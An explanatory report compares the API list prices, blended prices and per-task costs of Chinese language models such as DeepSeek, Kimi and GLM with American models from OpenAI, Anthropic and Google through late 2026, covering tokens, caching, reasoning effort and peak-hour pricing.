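# Cost and performance of low-cost Chinese language models compared with Western models

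## Who makes the low-cost Chinese models, and how are language models sold?

Large language models are computer programs trained on large amounts of text. They answer questions, write prose and code, and increasingly carry out long jobs on a computer with little supervision. The best-known ones come from three American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since the end of 2024, a group of Chinese developers has sold models that come close to the American ones on many tests, often for much less money. The gaps in performance and price depend on the month, the model and the job, and comparing prices that cover different things causes a good deal of confusion.

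Seven Chinese developers matter most here. DeepSeek (which grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou), Moonshot AI, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and MiniMax do little besides AI. Alibaba's main businesses are online shopping and cloud computing, Tencent's are games and the messaging service WeChat, and Xiaomi's are phones and cars. All seven release models so often that any list is out of date within weeks. Simon Willison, a programmer, has kept a running log of the releases in *110 posts tagged “ai-in-china”* (2026), and Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, sorted many of them by licence for a Harvard lecture in October, *Open Language Models* (2026).

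| Developer | Recent model | Released | Can anyone download it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash | 10 September 2026 | Yes, MIT licence |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | Yes, since early November |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max; Qwen 3.8 27B | July 2026; August 2026 | Announced for Max; yes for 27B, Apache 2.0 licence |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Yes, custom licence |
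| MiniMax | M3 | by July 2026 | Yes, custom licence |
| Tencent | Hy4 Preview | 29 August 2026 | Yes |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | by October 2026 | Yes, MIT licence |

DeepSeek's entry, V4.1 Flash, is the smallest model in its new family, but the company found that it beat the older and larger V4 Pro. From 14 September, DeepSeek (2026) sent all V4 Pro requests to V4.1 Flash, and said it would continue to do so until a V4.1 Pro arrived.

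The Western models usually used for comparison are OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, and Google's Gemini 4 models. Articles from the summer of 2026 use Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were the newest at the time. The Western models in these comparisons are mostly American, and the main European developer is Mistral, in France.

### Tokens and the three prices

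Ordinary users pay for a chat app or a monthly subscription. Companies that build software with a model usually connect to it through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send text to another, and pay for what they use. Price comparisons nearly always use API prices.

Sellers charge for language models by the token, a piece of text that may be a whole word or part of one. Moonshot AI's *Model Inference Pricing* gives the example of "antidisestablishmentarianism", which splits into several tokens, while a short common word usually takes one. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* estimates that 100 tokens equal about 75 English words, or one token for every four characters. DeepSeek's *Token & Token Usage* estimates about 0.3 of a token for an English character and 0.6 for a Chinese character. By these rules of thumb, the same English page would take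 about a fifth more tokens with DeepSeek than with OpenAI. Developers split text differently, so a million tokens from one seller is not quite the same amount of text as a million from another.

A price list normally gives three prices per million tokens for each model. Input is the text the customer sends. Output is the text the model writes, and it costs several times more. Cached input is text the provider has already processed for the same customer, usually within the last few minutes, and it costs much less because the provider reuses that work. When V4.1 Flash came out, DeepSeek's off-peak prices were $0.15 for input, $0.60 for output and $0.003 for cached input (Franzen, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, 2026). DeepSeek doubles all three prices at peak times. The early September 2026 version of its *Models & Pricing* set these at 01:00–04:00 and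 06:00–10:00 UTC on weekdays, which is office hours in China.

The cached price matters little for a chatbot but a great deal for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps and call tools such as a file editor or a web browser. At each step the software sends the model the whole history again. Suppose one step sends 100,000 tokens, of which 95,000 repeat the step before, and the model writes 1,000 tokens in reply. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices the step costs about $0.0016. If DeepSeek billed all the input as new, it would cost about $0.0156, more than nine times as much. DeepSeek said it redesigned the model partly because charges for cached text often make up a large share of an agent's bill.

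Sellers add further terms, so one model can have half a dozen prices on the same day. Moonshot stores repeated text (cached input) for five minutes by default, charges separately for that storage, and charges 60% of the standard price for large jobs that can wait. Its faster version of Kimi K3.1 Pro costs twice as much for everything except cached input.

### Paying for reasoning

Most current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and these reasoning tokens count as output. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* states that API customers pay for these tokens, which they never see. Anthropic also charges the output rate for the model's reasoning, its instructions to tools and its text to the user, according to *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*. A 300-word answer is about 400 tokens, so if the model first writes 4,000 tokens of reasoning, the customer pays for 4,400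 output tokens, eleven times the length of the answer.

How much a model reasons depends partly on a setting called reasoning effort. A higher setting usually gives a better answer but uses more tokens, and Anthropic describes its setting as a trade-off between thoroughness and saving tokens. Developers use different scales, so "high" at one company isn't necessarily equivalent to "high" at another. Kimi K3.1 Pro has low, medium and max, while Tencent's Hy4 Preview has only high and off.

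As a running joke, Willison tests each new model by asking it to draw a pelican on a bicycle in code. The July version of DeepSeek V4 Flash drew the bicycle in pieces at its default setting and did much better at high effort. Two drawings don't measure anything, but they illustrate how much one model's results can vary with effort, and why a test score is hard to use without the effort setting. A default setting can also use too much effort, which raises the cost. Willison thought Qwen 3.8 27B was excellent but complained that it overthinks wildly by default, and buyers pay for those extra tokens.

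### Hosts and open weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Lambert calls a model "open weights" if anyone can download its weights, and keeps "open source" for models whose developers also publish the training data and code. Few models are open source in this sense. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

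A host is a company that runs a model and sells access to it, whether or not it built the model. Only the developer and its chosen partners sell access to a closed model, but other companies can also host an open-weight one. Kimi K3 illustrates the difference because Moonshot began selling it eleven days before releasing the weights. At launch, OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to competing hosts, could offer the model only through Moonshot, according to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*. On the day the weights came out, Willison counted seven providers on OpenRouter.

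Most of those seven charged exactly what Moonshot charged. Prices for V4.1 Flash vary more. Merge's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a listing by a company that resells access to many models, shows nine sellers, with peak output prices from $0.42 (a temporary promotion) to $1.20 per million tokens. The licences may explain part of the difference. DeepSeek's MIT licence lets anyone run and resell the model, while K3's licence requires any company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot first. But K3 is also about five times the size of V4.1 Flash and more expensive to run, so the licences can't be the only reason.

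### Two comparisons that people run together

Whether a model is Chinese or Western and whether it is open or closed are separate questions, but they are easy to confuse because the best-known open models are Chinese and the best-known closed ones are American. Mozilla reported that in August 2026, eight of the ten models that handled the most text on OpenRouter had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight.

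There are many exceptions, though. On 1 December 2026 Amazon (2026) released Ergo, an American open-weight model for coding and agent work. The American start-up Thinking Machines had announced Inkling 2 Small in November, and Meta, Reflection AI and Nvidia also have open models. Some Chinese models, meanwhile, have been closed. Alibaba kept Qwen 3.7 Max closed in May 2026, then announced in July that it would release the weights of the model's successor. Kimi K3.1 Pro was closed in practice for its first week and a half, because Moonshot began selling it on 23 October and published the weights in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Anyone comparing open with closed models in the last week of October therefore had to leave out the strongest Chinese model or stretch the definition of "open" to include it.

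Amazon tested Ergo, its own open model, on AI SWE, a set of private software tasks from Amazon's businesses. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85.3% of them, Ergo 65.4% and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best of the Chinese models Amazon tried, 58.6%. The best open model therefore trails the best closed one by 20 points, and the best Chinese model trails the best Western one by 27. Amazon wrote the test and sells Ergo, so its ranking of Ergo above Kimi deserves some caution. Neither gap appears in Amazon's table for DeepSWE, a public coding test, where Kimi K3.1 Pro ranks first of all the models at 77.9%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 at 75.2%.

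### From DeepSeek V3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, on 20 January 2025. An early 2025 copy of DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists R1's output at $2.19 per million tokens, when OpenAI charged $60 for its own reasoning model, o1. On 27 January, shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that run AI, fell by about 17%. The company lost nearly $600 billion in value, at the time the largest one-day loss for any company in US stock market history. Investors feared that if a strong model needed so much less computing, demand for Nvidia's chips would fall. The shares had recovered by the summer of 2025.

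Moonshot released Kimi K2, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters, in July 2025. Parameters are a model's weights, and their number is a common but unreliable gauge of its ability. DeepSeek updated V3 during the rest of that year and released previews of its next generation, V4 Pro and V4 Flash, on 24 April 2026. In *DeepSeek V4*, Willison (2026) judged V4 Pro to be the largest open-weight model yet and described the two models as "almost on the frontier, a fraction of the price".

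Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and it drew more attention than any Chinese model since R1. According to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), developers preferred it for website coding to every leading American model in blind tests by Arena, a site where people vote between unlabelled answers. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* says the model still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. It was also expensive for a Chinese model, at $3 per million tokens for input and $15 for output, which Axios noted was about the price of Anthropic's mid-range models.

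Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, was better and cheaper, at $2 for input and $10 for output. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Willison noted that OpenAI charged the same for GPT-6.1 Sol and that Claude Opus 5.5 cost twice as much. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 on its Intelligence Index, an average of several tests, compared with 53 for GPT-6 Astra and 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 at the time. Willison thought this was the first time an open-weight model, or one about to become open-weight, had scored so high against the leading models.

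Less than six weeks later, the same model scored in the low 40s, by Lambert's recollection in *Podcast #21* (2026). Kimi's score fell because Artificial Analysis had moved to version 5 of its index, which changed the scale. Prices can change as quickly. At the end of July, DeepSeek charged $0.27 per million output tokens for V4 Flash, and by early September it charged $0.66 off-peak and $1.32 at peak for the same version. A claim that a Chinese model matches a Western one for less money therefore needs to include a price, a measure of quality and a date.

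## How do the list prices compare?

The most expensive language models on sale in December 2026 are all American. Among the rest, Chinese and American models cost roughly the same, and some of the cheapest are American. The overlap is recent. In mid-July, DeepSeek charged $0.87 per million output tokens for its best model, while the cheapest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family cost $6.

The table groups models by output price. All prices are in US dollars per million tokens, at the standard rate on the date shown.

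| Group | Model | Country | Input | Cached input | Output | Price as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | GPT-6 Astra | US | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 | 31 October |
| Top | Claude Fable 5.1 | US | $10.00 | $0.25 | $50.00 | 4 October |
| Top | Claude Opus 5.5 | US | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | 4 October |
| Top | Gemini 4 Argon | US | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | 1 December |
| Top | Kimi K3 | China | $3.00 | $0.30 | $15.00 | September |
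| Middle | Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 | October |
| Middle | GPT-6.1 Sol | US | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | 31 October |
| Middle | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | US | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 | 4 October |
| Middle | GPT-6.1 Terra | US | $1.00 | $0.05 | $5.00 | 31 October |
| Middle | GLM-5.3 | China | $1.40 | – | $4.40 | September |
| Middle | Gemini 3.8 Flash (half-price offer) | US | $0.75 | $0.075 | $3.75 | 30 November |
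| Cheapest | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak | China | $0.30 | $0.006 | $1.20 | 10 September |
| Cheapest | GPT-5.6 Luna | US | $0.20 | $0.02 | $1.20 | 31 October |
| Cheapest | MiniMax M3 | China | $0.30 | – | $1.20 | September |
| Cheapest | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | China | $0.15 | $0.003 | $0.60 | 10 September |
| Cheapest | GPT-6 Luna | US | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | 31 October |
| Cheapest | MiMo-V2.5 Flash | China | $0.10 | – | $0.30 | September |

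The American prices come from Anthropic's *Pricing*, Google Cloud's price list and OpenAI's rate card for business customers. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists K3.1 Pro at $2 and $10, with a 90% discount on cached input. The figures for GLM-5.3, MiniMax M3 and MiMo-V2.5 Flash come from Franzen's September comparison, which leaves out cached prices. The rows for Fable and Astra are the most likely to be out of date, because Anthropic and OpenAI released newer versions in November.

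Kimi K3 is the only Chinese model in the top group and the cheapest one there. Moonshot still sells it alongside K3.1 Pro, which is better and cheaper, so new customers seem to have little reason to choose K3.

In the middle group, Kimi K3.1 Pro, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 all cost $2 for input and $10 for output. GPT-6.1 Sol costs half as much as the other two for cached input. GLM-5.3 costs 30% less than these three for input and 56% less for output.

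The cheapest Chinese and American models overlap in price. GPT-6 Luna costs less than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for input and output at every hour of the day, but more for cached input. The lowest price in Franzen's list was also for an American model, Meta's Muse Spark, which cost $0.10 for input and $0.20 for output at a special "Contributor" rate. Its ordinary prices were $1.25 and $4.25.

Discounts and long-prompt surcharges change the comparison for some buyers. Anthropic takes 50% off large jobs that can wait, which brings Sonnet 5.5 down to $1 and $5. K3.1 Pro has the same list price, but Moonshot takes only 40% off, so the same kind of job costs a fifth more, at $1.20 and $6. Anthropic charges its newer models' normal rate for prompts of up to a million tokens, while OpenAI doubles the input price and raises the output price by half once a prompt passes 272,000 tokens.

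### How prices moved in 2026

DeepSeek began the year's price cuts. V4 Flash launched in April at $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output, and V4 Pro at $1.74 and $3.48, according to the software company Apidog. Within days DeepSeek cut the cached price to a tenth of its launch level. It also ran a 75% discount on V4 Pro that was due to end on 31 May. The discussion thread *DeepSeek makes the V4 Pro price discount permanent* quotes the company's notice that the price would stay at a quarter of the original. *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified* (karozieminski, 2026) dates that decision to 22 May. From then on, V4 Pro cost $0.435 for input and $0.87 for output.

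Moonshot's prices have risen since Kimi K2.5. *Kimi K2.6 Pricing* (Super Jarvis, 2026) recorded $0.60 and $3 for K2.5 and $0.95 and $4 for K2.6, which was new in April. Kimi K3 came out in July at $3 and $15, both more than three times the K2.6 prices. K3.1 Pro's lower prices reversed nearly half of that rise in October, but they are still more than twice those of K2.6. Moonshot closed its K2 models to new customers on 31 October and plans to retire them by the end of December, according to Kimi's *Model Pricing*.

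OpenAI cut its prices on 30 July, two weeks after K3 came out. The price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in the family, fell by 80%, from $1 and $6 to $0.20 and $1.20. The price of the mid-sized Terra fell by 20%. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) described cheaper Chinese open-weight models as one source of pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their higher prices. OpenAI at first kept the price of Sol, the largest model, unchanged, but on 21 August it put Sol on promotion at $4 and $20 instead of $5 and $30, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum.

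Anthropic and Google made their prices more attractive without cutting any standard rate. Anthropic had announced a September price increase for Claude Sonnet 5 but kept the price at $2 and $10, according to eesel AI's *Anthropic API pricing in 2026* (2026). By early September, Google was selling its Gemini Flash models at half price. That offer ends on 31 December, after which Gemini 3.8 Flash will cost $1.50 and $7.50.

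DeepSeek raised its prices sharply in August, then reversed part of the increase in September when it launched V4.1 Flash. On 22 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol at $2 and $10 and GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50. Yotta Labs' *GPT-6 Astra Price* (2026) described these as half the prices of the models they replaced. By early October Anthropic was selling Opus 5.5 for 20% less than Opus 5.

The latest big change was a price increase. Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon at $2 and $10, the same as Kimi K3.1 Pro. That offer ended on 30 November, and both models now cost $4 and $20, twice Kimi's price.

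The American companies also cut the price of cached input by more than their headline prices suggest. Anthropic reduced it from $1 to $0.25 between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, leaving every other price unchanged, and from $0.50 to $0.20 between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. OpenAI halved it between GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. Cached input makes up most of what an agent reads, so much of the autumn's price competition doesn't show up in the input and output prices.

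### DeepSeek's peak hours

DeepSeek first announced, without a start date, that it would charge double during Chinese office hours, and customers expected to pay the regular price at other times. When DeepSeek (2026) set the start date for 16 August, it also raised the regular price.

Caixin Global's *DeepSeek launches V4-Pro and raises API prices by as much as 1,100%* (2026) lists the old and new rates. The 1,100% increase applies only to cached input at peak times, which rose from 0.025 to 0.3 yuan per million tokens. Output rose from 6 yuan per million tokens to 27 at peak times (4.5 times as much) and 13.5 off-peak (2.25 times as much).

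Some articles give DeepSeek's peak output price as $1.32 and others as $1.20, but the two figures are for different models. On 8 September DeepSeek's price page listed $1.32 for V4 Flash. Two days later V4.1 Flash replaced that model, with output at $0.60 off-peak and $1.20 at peak. According to the blog post *DeepSeek v4.1 Flash is here with a new price*, the price of cached input fell by 57%, other input by 32% and output by 9%. TechNode (2026) reported output prices of 4 yuan off-peak and 8 yuan at peak, and 8 yuan is about $1.20 at DeepSeek's usual conversion.

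DeepSeek planned to answer all V4 Pro requests with V4.1 Flash but canceled the plan before it took effect, according to Yotta Labs (2026).

How much the peak rate adds to a bill depends on where the customer works. In New York in winter, the peak hours run from 8 p.m. to 11 p.m. and from 1 a.m. to 5 a.m., so an American office pays the off-peak price throughout the working day. In Paris they cover 7 a.m. to 11 a.m., most of the working morning. Peak hours make up 35 of the 168 hours in a week, so running a program at a steady rate day and night costs about 21% more than the off-peak price, or roughly $0.73 per million output tokens.

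These are DeepSeek's own prices, and other hosts set theirs separately. On OpenRouter, V4.1 Flash's output price dropped from $0.60 to $0.20 on 24 November and returned to $0.60 two days later, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek AI Updates Pricing for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 Amid Official Release* (2026).

### Turning three prices into one

Each model has three prices, so it's often unclear which of two models is cheaper. One may have cheaper output and the other cheaper cached input. A blended price solves this by averaging the three prices, weighted by an assumed mix of tokens.

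Suppose that out of every ten tokens, seven are cached input, two are new input and one is output. For Kimi K3, which charges $0.30, $3 and $15, the blended price is

(7 × $0.30 + 2 × $3 + 1 × $15) ÷ 10 = $2.31 per million tokens.

An older and simpler mix has three input tokens for every output token and ignores caching:

(3 × $3 + 1 × $15) ÷ 4 = $6.00 per million tokens.

K3 costs the same in both cases, but one blended price is 2.6 times the other. Two articles can therefore correctly give very different prices for the same model on the same day. In October, Artificial Analysis was still using the older mix to sort closed models into price classes.

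Neither mix is very close to that of a long agent job. The agent step in the earlier example had 95,000 cached tokens, 5,000 new ones and 1,000 of output, a mix of 95 to 5 to 1. The next table shows the blended prices for all three mixes, calculated from the list prices above.

| Model | 3 input : 1 output | 7 cached : 2 input : 1 output | 95 cached : 5 input : 1 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $8.00 | $2.94 | $0.58 |
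| Kimi K3 | $6.00 | $2.31 | $0.58 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $4.00 | $1.54 | $0.39 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $4.00 | $1.47 | $0.29 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak | $0.53 | $0.18 | $0.032 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $0.26 | $0.092 | $0.016 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.20 | $0.077 | $0.019 |

Kimi K3 is 25% cheaper than Claude Opus 5.5 on the simplest mix but costs almost exactly the same on the agent mix. Its input and output are cheaper, but its cached input costs 50% more, and the agent mix is nearly all cached input. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs the same as GPT-6.1 Sol on the simplest mix and about a third more on the agent mix.

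Whether DeepSeek is cheaper than GPT-6 Luna depends on the mix and the time of day. Off-peak, DeepSeek is 31% more expensive on the simplest mix and 20% more on the 7:2:1 mix, but 16% cheaper on the agent mix, because its cached input costs less than a third of Luna's. At peak, DeepSeek is more expensive on all three mixes.

The cost ratio between two models is the same for every mix of input, cached input and output tokens only if all three prices differ by the same factor. In September, GPT-5.6 Sol cost a third more than Kimi K3 for each type of token, so it cost a third more on any mix.

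Blended prices leave out the fee that several companies, including Anthropic and Moonshot, charge for storing text in the cache, on top of the fee for reading it back, so their customers pay a little more than the table suggests. Comparing blended prices is also accurate only if both models use the same number of tokens for the same job, and they often don't.

### Are Chinese models "60 to 90 percent cheaper"?

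The common claim that Chinese models are cheaper than Western ones is true of some pairs of models. GLM-5.3 is 65% cheaper than Claude Opus 5.5 for input and 78% cheaper for output. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is 70% to 88% cheaper than GPT-6.1 Terra for input and output, depending on the time of day. Kimi K3.1 Pro is 80% cheaper than GPT-6 Astra.

The price gap is very different for other pairs of models. Kimi K3.1 Pro is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 and the same price as GPT-6.1 Sol. Even off-peak, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash costs 50% more than GPT-6 Luna for input and 20% more for output. In most of the pairs that support the claim, the American model is from a higher price group than the Chinese one. That can be a fair comparison if the cheaper model does the buyer's job equally well, which list prices don't show.

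Claims of larger gaps usually depend on an unusual choice of Western model. Codersera (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro at 35 times cheaper on input and 86 times cheaper on output. Those ratios match a comparison with Claude Opus 4.1, which costs $15 for input and $75 for output and is one of Anthropic's oldest and most expensive listed models. Against Claude Opus 5, at $5 and $25, V4 Pro's discounted price would have been about 11 times cheaper on input and 29 times cheaper on output, which are still big differences but only a third of the size.

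The claim that Chinese models are "up to 100 times" cheaper comes from cached input. Franzen imagined an agent that keeps 500,000 tokens in the cache and reads them 100 times. Those reads would cost $0.15 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash off-peak, $15 with Kimi K3, $20 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $25 with Claude Opus 5. The gap of exactly 100 times is between DeepSeek and Kimi, which are both Chinese, and the gaps between DeepSeek and the American models are bigger. Franzen may have understated the gap with Sol. A 500,000-token prompt triggers OpenAI's surcharge for long prompts, which would raise Sol's bill to $40 at late-September prices.

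These figures cover only cached input, as Franzen pointed out, not new input or output. They also compare DeepSeek's small, cheap model with expensive ones. With the surcharge, GPT-6 Luna would cost $1 for the same job, less than seven times DeepSeek's price. Claude Opus 5.5, which came out after Franzen's article, would cost $10, compared with $25 for Opus 5.

The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026) examined 358 models on OpenRouter and found that closed models cost a median of 5.6 times as much as open-weight ones, with a plausible range of 3.75 to 9.05. The gap showed no clear trend between 2023 and November 2026. The open group includes American and European models, so this is not a direct comparison of Chinese and Western prices. The median also doesn't match models by ability, so a small open model counts as much as a flagship.

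The price ratio between two models can change within a week. On 15 August, GPT-5.6 Sol's output cost 34 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro's ($30 against $0.87). By 21 August, after DeepSeek's price increase and OpenAI's promotion, Sol's output cost ten times as much off-peak and five times as much at peak.

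## What does a finished task cost?

List prices and blended prices don't account for how many tokens a model uses to finish a task. In July, Kimi K3's list prices were 40% lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's for input and 50% lower for output. But in Artificial Analysis' tests, K3 cost only 10% less per task, at $0.94 compared with $1.04 for Sol.

Each time a program calls a model, the customer pays

(new input tokens × input price) + (cached input tokens × cached price) + (output tokens × output price),

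where output includes the reasoning. The cost of a task is the sum of this over every call the model makes before it finishes. The prices come from the price list, but the token counts depend on the model.

### Why models use different numbers of tokens

Of the factors that determine a task's cost, the length of the reasoning often varies most. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash the same contest problem about lottery odds. Both solved it in much the same way, with final answers of 562 and 586 tokens. But GPT-5.2 wrote 461 tokens of reasoning first, and Gemini wrote 11,749. GPT-5.2's output cost about 1.4 cents at $14 per million output tokens, and Gemini's cost about 3.7 cents at $3 per million.

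In agent work, cost also depends on the number of steps, because each step sends the model the whole history again. If every step adds k tokens to the history, the model reads k + 2k + … + nk = k × n(n + 1) ÷ 2 tokens over n steps, so twice as many steps means about four times as much input. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on coding tasks in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*. When they raised GPT-5.6 Sol's effort from low to extra high, its average number of steps rose from 14.7 to 28.4 (1.9 times as many) and its input cost rose from $0.17 to $0.60 (3.5 times as much).

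Some models also take more steps than others on the same job. In the AA-Briefcase test, agents produce spreadsheets, presentations and other office documents from thousands of source files. In July Artificial Analysis counted an average of 83 steps per task for Kimi K3, 67 for Claude Fable 5 and 50 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each step added the same amount of text and the models reread all earlier text at every step, K3 would have read 2.7 times as much input as Sol.

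Caching makes most of that repeated reading cheap, as long as the text is still in the cache. With Kimi K3.1 Pro, a million input tokens cost about $0.22 if 99% come from the cache and $0.38 if 90% do. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash off-peak, the same drop quadruples the cost, from $0.0045 to $0.018, because DeepSeek's discount on cached text is much deeper. Costs are therefore most sensitive to the hit rate (the share of input that comes from the cache) for models with the lowest cached prices. If an agent waits ten minutes for a person's approval, it can lose its cache, and its whole history is then billed at the full input price.

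The last difference is the tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens. Developers charge for their own tokens, which Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* calls native tokens. Artificial Analysis therefore uses native tokens to calculate costs, although it compares speeds in OpenAI's tokens. English text takes roughly a fifth more tokens with DeepSeek than with OpenAI, so a DeepSeek price is effectively about 20% higher than it looks next to an OpenAI price. This matters when two prices are close, but it is small next to a 25-fold difference in reasoning.

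### How Artificial Analysis calculates cost per task

Artificial Analysis adds up the cost of running each model through the benchmarks in its Intelligence Index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it takes token counts from the provider's usage reports and recounts the text itself only in the rare cases where a provider reports none. For the share of input served from cache, it uses live measurements of each model's typical hit rate, since the rate on the day of the test might be unusual. It uses the developer's own prices or, if there are none, the median across hosts, and includes charges for storing text in the cache.

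It then combines the benchmarks:

cost per task = the sum, over all benchmarks, of weight × (cost of running the benchmark ÷ number of tasks in it).

The average cost per task depends heavily on how the benchmarks are weighted. In version 5.0.1 of the index, AA-Briefcase has 91 long office tasks and AA-Omniscience has 3,000 short factual questions, and each counts for 15%. Suppose a model spends $10 on each office task and one cent on each question. A plain average over the 3,091 tasks is about $0.30, but an average that gives the two benchmarks equal weight is about $5. Artificial Analysis (2026) used a plain average when it introduced the measure in June and later switched to the weighted one. The figure is useful for comparing models, but because it combines very different jobs, it is little help in estimating what a particular company's own work would cost.

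Cost figures from different dates often don't match. When Artificial Analysis changed its method on 30 July, it expected costs to rise slightly and comparisons between models to change little. But in August The Next Web's *DeepSeek’s V4-Flash is the cheapest well-known AI model to run* gave the firm's figures as $0.86 for Kimi K3 and $1.86 for GPT-5.6 Sol. K3's cost advantage had grown from 10% to 54% in a few weeks, although neither developer had raised its list price.

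### Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash

These are Artificial Analysis' results from 17 July, the day after K3 came out, on version 4.1 of the index.

| Model | Country | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | US | 60 | $2.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max effort | US | 59 | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 57 | $0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, max effort | US | 56 | $1.80 |
| Grok 4.5, high effort | US | 54 | $0.31 |
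| GLM-5.2, max effort | China | 51 | $0.32 |
| Muse Spark 1.1, extra high effort | US | 51 | $0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, max effort | US | 51 | $0.21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, max effort | China | 44 | $0.04 |

Most of the figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). The three models that scored 51 cost between $0.21 and $0.32 per task, and the Chinese one was the most expensive. DeepSeek was far cheaper than all the other models but also had the lowest score.

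K3's prices were 40% to 50% below Sol's for all three kinds of token. If K3 had used as many tokens of each kind as Sol, it would have cost between $0.52 and $0.62 per task. It actually cost $0.94, so it must have used roughly 1.5 to 1.8 times as many tokens, weighted by price. This is at the low end of the range in an older study of Grok 4-generation models. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that open-weight models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, and up to ten times as many on simple factual questions.

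Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Moonshot's K3 used about 132 million output tokens to complete the whole index, compared with 166 million for its previous model, Kimi K2.6. K3's output price was $15 per million tokens and K2.6's was $4, so the output bill rose from about $664 to $1,980. Because K3 used fewer tokens, its bill was only about three times as high, even though its price was 3.75 times as high.

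The saving disappeared on long office work, however. On AA-Briefcase, K3 wrote 120,000 output tokens per task, compared with K2.6's 42,000, and took 83 steps instead of 54. Its cost per task rose about tenfold, to $10.57. Output accounts for only $1.80 of that at list price, so nearly all the rest must have been input that K3 reread at each step. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that Claude Opus 5, released a week after K3, cost $10.41 per task on the same test at high effort and ranked above K3. Opus 5's list prices are 67% higher than K3's.

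DeepSeek V4 Flash, by contrast, uses a lot of tokens but is still very cheap. The 31 July version scored 50 on the index, one point behind GPT-5.6 Luna, and cost about 60% less per task, even after OpenAI cut Luna's price. Willison estimated from a chart that it cost about $0.028 per task. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it used 206 million output tokens, more than 1.5 times as many as K3, which cost $58 at $0.28 per million. Artificial Analysis thought a key reason for the low total was DeepSeek's discount of about 98% on cached input, compared with the 90% most sellers offer.

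A small independent test found something similar for another Chinese model. The developers of Ruby on Rails, a widely used framework for building websites, gave models 21 coding tasks and three attempts at each. GLM-5.3 Flash, a small model from Z.ai, passed 52 of 63 attempts for a total of $3.31, or about five cents per attempt (Ruby on Rails, 2026). Grok 4.6 passed the same share at fifteen times the cost.

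DeepSeek's advantage shrank within weeks. *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed*, an August article, noted that Luna was nearly as capable as the new V4 Pro and now cost less per task.

### How reasoning effort changes the bill

The effort setting can matter more than the choice of developer. The next table shows some of Artificial Analysis' autumn results on version 4.3 of the index, where scores are lower because the tests are harder.

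| Model | Effort | Score | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | max | 39 | $0.27 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | low | 39 | $1.10 | 2.6 |
| Kimi K3 | low | 30 | $1.15 | – |
| Kimi K3 | max | 44 | $2.00 | 17.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | medium | 45 | $2.19 | 5.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | low | 47 | $2.37 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | high | 48 | $3.61 | 8.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | extra high | 50 | $4.88 | 11.7 |
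| Claude Opus 5 | max | 51 | $5.86 | 13.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | max | 53 | $7.63 | – |

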